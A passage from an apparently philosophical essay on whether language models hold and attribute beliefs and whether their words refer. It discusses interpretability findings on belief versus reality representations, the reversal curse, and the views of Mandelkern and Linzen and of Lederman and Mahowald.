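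Steele and colleagues call the part they found a value slot. The slot did not distinguish belief from reality. When they chose the directions to control answers about Anna's belief, the same swap also controlled answers about the real cup, and vice versa. On the other kind of question, the swap had on average 87 to 95 per cent of its original effect in the three main models.

They found the distinction at the end of the question instead. They took activations from another story, which stated a belief about a different object of a different colour, and copied a small part of them into the last word of a question about Anna's cup. The model never answered with the colour from the other story, as it would have if the copied part had contained a colour. Instead, when it would normally have given the cup's real colour, it gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be. The corresponding part from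 a statement about reality had the opposite effect. Both effects occurred in every case. They call these parts routers. Using the wrong router produced at most 28 per cent of the effect of the right one. When they removed the belief router from OLMo-2, its correct answers about belief fell from 96 per cent to zero, while removing a random part made almost no difference.

They also tested beliefs that the text doesn't state. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. When they changed which painter Carol saw, the smaller Qwen model changed its answer about her belief in 99 per cent of cases. The value slot for these beliefs largely overlapped with the one for stated beliefs.

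In one of their control experiments, a probe on the colour words in one Qwen model predicted with perfect accuracy whether a colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. But the value slot at the same words did not select between the two. A researcher who had used only the probe might have wrongly concluded that she had found the mechanism that separates belief from reality.

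Steele and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They used a few short templates and a small set of colours, and they did not test whether a model can predict what Anna will do. They haven't located the part of the network that works out a belief from what a character saw. One control failed on Qwen, where copying in the belief router sometimes disrupted answers to questions that were already about belief. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models met the study's accuracy requirements on only one of five samples of test items, although the larger model met them on all five. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of the states they found is a belief.

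These experiments study beliefs that a model attributes to somebody else. The reality router may not reveal the model's own beliefs either, because it selects what the text presents as fact, and the text is a story about a cup that doesn't exist. But the experiments do make progress on telling attitudes apart, because the model seems to store the colour in one place and determine elsewhere whether to report it as Anna's belief or as fact.

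They don't test whether the model's belief reports are opaque, because Anna is wrong about the cup's colour but not about which cup it is. To test opacity, the tester could add to the story that the cup is Ben's birthday present and that Anna doesn't know this, then ask the model whether Anna thinks Ben's present is blue. Answering yes would give a transparent report, and answering no an opaque one. Both answers are defensible, so the tester would have to specify which kind of report she wanted.

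Tests of false-belief reasoning based only on models' answers have given mixed results. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* that models in earlier studies took some account of what a character could know, but did worse than people and often failed after small changes to the story. In their own tests of 41 open models, larger ones tended to do better.

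Failing such a test doesn't show that a model lacks the necessary representations. Steele and colleagues asked Qwen models what one character thought about another's false belief. A 7-billion-parameter model was right 9 per cent of the time without training to follow instructions and 94 per cent of the time with it. But the version without that training answered almost perfectly when the prompt guided it through the two steps.

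Some models have also been worse at reporting a user's beliefs than a third person's. Suppose a user says he believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and then asks whether he believes it. The right answer is yes, even though the wall isn't visible from there. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, found that models scored 80.7 per cent on tasks about a third person's beliefs but only 54.4 per cent on first-person ones. A later version of the study covered 24 models. According to Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, all of them had systematic trouble with false statements beginning "I believe that".

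### One fact, two descriptions

A model that handles opaque reports can't treat a name as contributing the same thing to every sentence. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) gives a short proof. If every expression had one fixed meaning, and the meaning of a sentence depended only on the meanings of its parts, swapping expressions with the same meaning would never change the meaning of the sentence. But in an opaque report, such a swap can change the meaning. Frege reached a similar conclusion when he let names refer to their senses inside a that-clause.

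Models have also failed at a kind of substitution in their own knowledge. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, later found the same one-sidedness in ordinary training. They gave GPT-3 extra training on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description 97 per cent of the time. When they put the name first, it almost never could, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Real facts showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother,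 Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name him when asked who her son was. Across the celebrities tested, it could name the parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

This case resembles that of Oedipus, except that Oedipus lacks the information that Jocasta is his mother, while GPT-4 had the information about Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not retrieve it from her name. When the fact was in the prompt, GPT-4 could reverse it easily. Many people similarly know the alphabet but struggle to recite it backwards.

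Researchers also have to be careful about what counts as a reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B in "A is B" doesn't always give a sentence that follows from the original. For example, "a cat is a mammal" doesn't imply "a mammal is a cat". A fair test uses the inverse relation, such as asking a model trained on "Mary is Tom's mother" whose child Tom is.

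Later models do much better. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the preceding passage. Among encoded facts, GPT-5 answered questions in the original direction correctly 82.9 per cent of the time and reversed ones 74 per cent of the time. When it could reason before answering, the gap fell from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, none of the 13 models did more than slightly worse on the reversed form, and nine did better. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the connection in both directions but could not always recall it.

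A model may still store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide parts of a sentence and make the model restore them. With two such methods, models answered 86 and 45 per cent of reversed questions about invented celebrities. They answered none if the training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for. Inside the successful models, the activations for a fact and for its reversal were far apart. A simple classifier also could not use the difference between activations to reliably distinguish a fact and its reversal from two separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a more complicated connection, but it suggests two entries instead of one.

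Someone who identifies a belief with a stored item may say that such a model has two beliefs where we would count one. Dennett could say that it has one belief if it answers and acts appropriately whichever way we ask. Maida and Shapiro's network also kept two nodes for one telephone number and joined them with a proposition. So success under two descriptions is evidence that a model connects them, but not that it has a single internal object. Nor is it evidence that the descriptions match a real object, since Uriah Hawthorne doesn't exist.

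### Do a model's words refer?

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) compare two occurrences of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants crawling over sand happen to trace the words. In the other, a student called Luke texts the sentence to someone. The ants' tracks aren't about anybody, but Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke may have read only one sentence about Peano, which contained the same mistake. His belief about Peano would then fit Gödel better, but his message would still be about Peano.

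Their explanation is that Luke got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) makes the same point about "John is in Paris". We won't find out what "Paris" refers to if we look only at the speaker.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model trained on text alone may be able to refer to things. Many people think it can't, because it has encountered only strings of symbols, and a symbol's form doesn't determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have histories. A model's "Peano" comes from texts whose writers were referring to Peano, and that may be enough for it to refer to him, even if the model has no access to this history. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen of text. If he learned to use the screen competently, most people would accept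 that his "Peano" referred to Peano.

Izzy's case shows that a speaker doesn't need to have seen anything, but he is a person with wishes of his own, and one of his messages asks to be let out. That may be partly why we accept his words as meaningful. Mandelkern and Linzen recognise that a speaker may need at least an unspoken intention to use a name as other people do, and they leave open whether a model could have one. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that reference depends on outside facts but doubts that reference is possible without speakers' intentions. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the title suggests, and is largely about whether a model could have the sort of simple intention that we readily attribute to a small child.

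Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, distinguish what a word refers to from what whoever produces it refers to. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. It still refers to him on a photocopy, even if the page fell into the copier by accident. They call the biographer's reference basic and the photocopy's derivative. If a language model, like a library, is only a technology for passing on what people have written, all its reference must be derivative.

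New sentences are not a serious problem for the library view. A simple program might replace the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Barack Obama". Nobody may have written the resulting sentence before, but the program took both the name and the form of the sentence from people. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models similarly pass on the intelligibility of their training texts, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

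New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", a critical figure in the French Revolution who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though probably no text in the training data used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald also propose asking a model to draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts, which would not have existed before.

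Human intentions might still supply the reference, and Lederman and Mahowald consider where they could come in:

- People who rate a model's answers during training might supply them, but models without this training can probably do the task too.
- The model's creators might supply them. But if one team built a model to chat and another built the same model to measure the probability of sentences, it would be odd if only the first model's words had meaning.
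- The user might intend the new name to stand for whoever the text describes. But a random prompt might, by chance, contain the same request.
- Readers might supply the meaning, which they think is the most promising answer. But readers could also understand marks left in sand by the wind.

A defender of the library view can also deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald think it may be simpler to say that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. On Dennett's kind of view, this is some evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions, just as Smolin and Wilder's success in predicting decisions is.

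The model may simply have used the same internal states for Marion Starlight that it uses for Robespierre. The new name would then be a code name that gets its reference from "Robespierre", which the model learned from human texts. Researchers could test this on an open model by replacing those states with the ones for another revolutionary and checking whether Marion's biography changed. The description alone doesn't settle whom the name stands for, because Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and died on the same day as Robespierre. The code-name explanation wouldn't apply to the new picture, since its parts have no older names. But the picture is in the conversation, and what the model later writes about its parts depends on it, so the model is causally connected to the things it names.

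A word's reference also doesn't show that the machine that produced it represents anything. The name "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to the poet, though nothing inside the copier represents him.

### From content to object

The owner of the booking assistant might use any of this evidence to support her report that it believes that Rosa's closes at nine:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
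|---|---|---|
| A unit responds to mentions of Rosa's | The assistant has something like a concept of Rosa's | What it takes to be true of Rosa's |
| A probe reads out the closing time | Information about the closing time is present | Whether the assistant uses it |
| Changing a state changes the answer or the booking | The assistant uses a state with roughly this content | Whether it believes the content or attributes it to somebody else |
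| It gives the same answer for "Rosa's" and "the Italian place on Mill Street" | It connects the two descriptions | Whether one real place fits both |
| Records show where it got the name and the closing time | Which restaurant the information came from | Whether it believes the information |

The first four kinds of evidence would be the same if the assistant had read an identical listing for a different Rosa's. To find out which restaurant the listing was for, the owner has to trace it. She can often do this because an assistant that searches the web can keep a record of the pages it reads. Tracing information from training is much harder, because texts about many restaurants called Rosa's may have contributed to the same weights.

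Sometimes she won't find an answer even with complete records. Suppose the assistant took its telephone number for Rosa's from the Leeds listing and its closing time from the York one. Its notional world contains one restaurant, which has that number and closes at nine. If it calls to book a table, the telephone will ring in Leeds. But the closing time came from York, and there may be no fact about which of the two restaurants it believes closes at nine.
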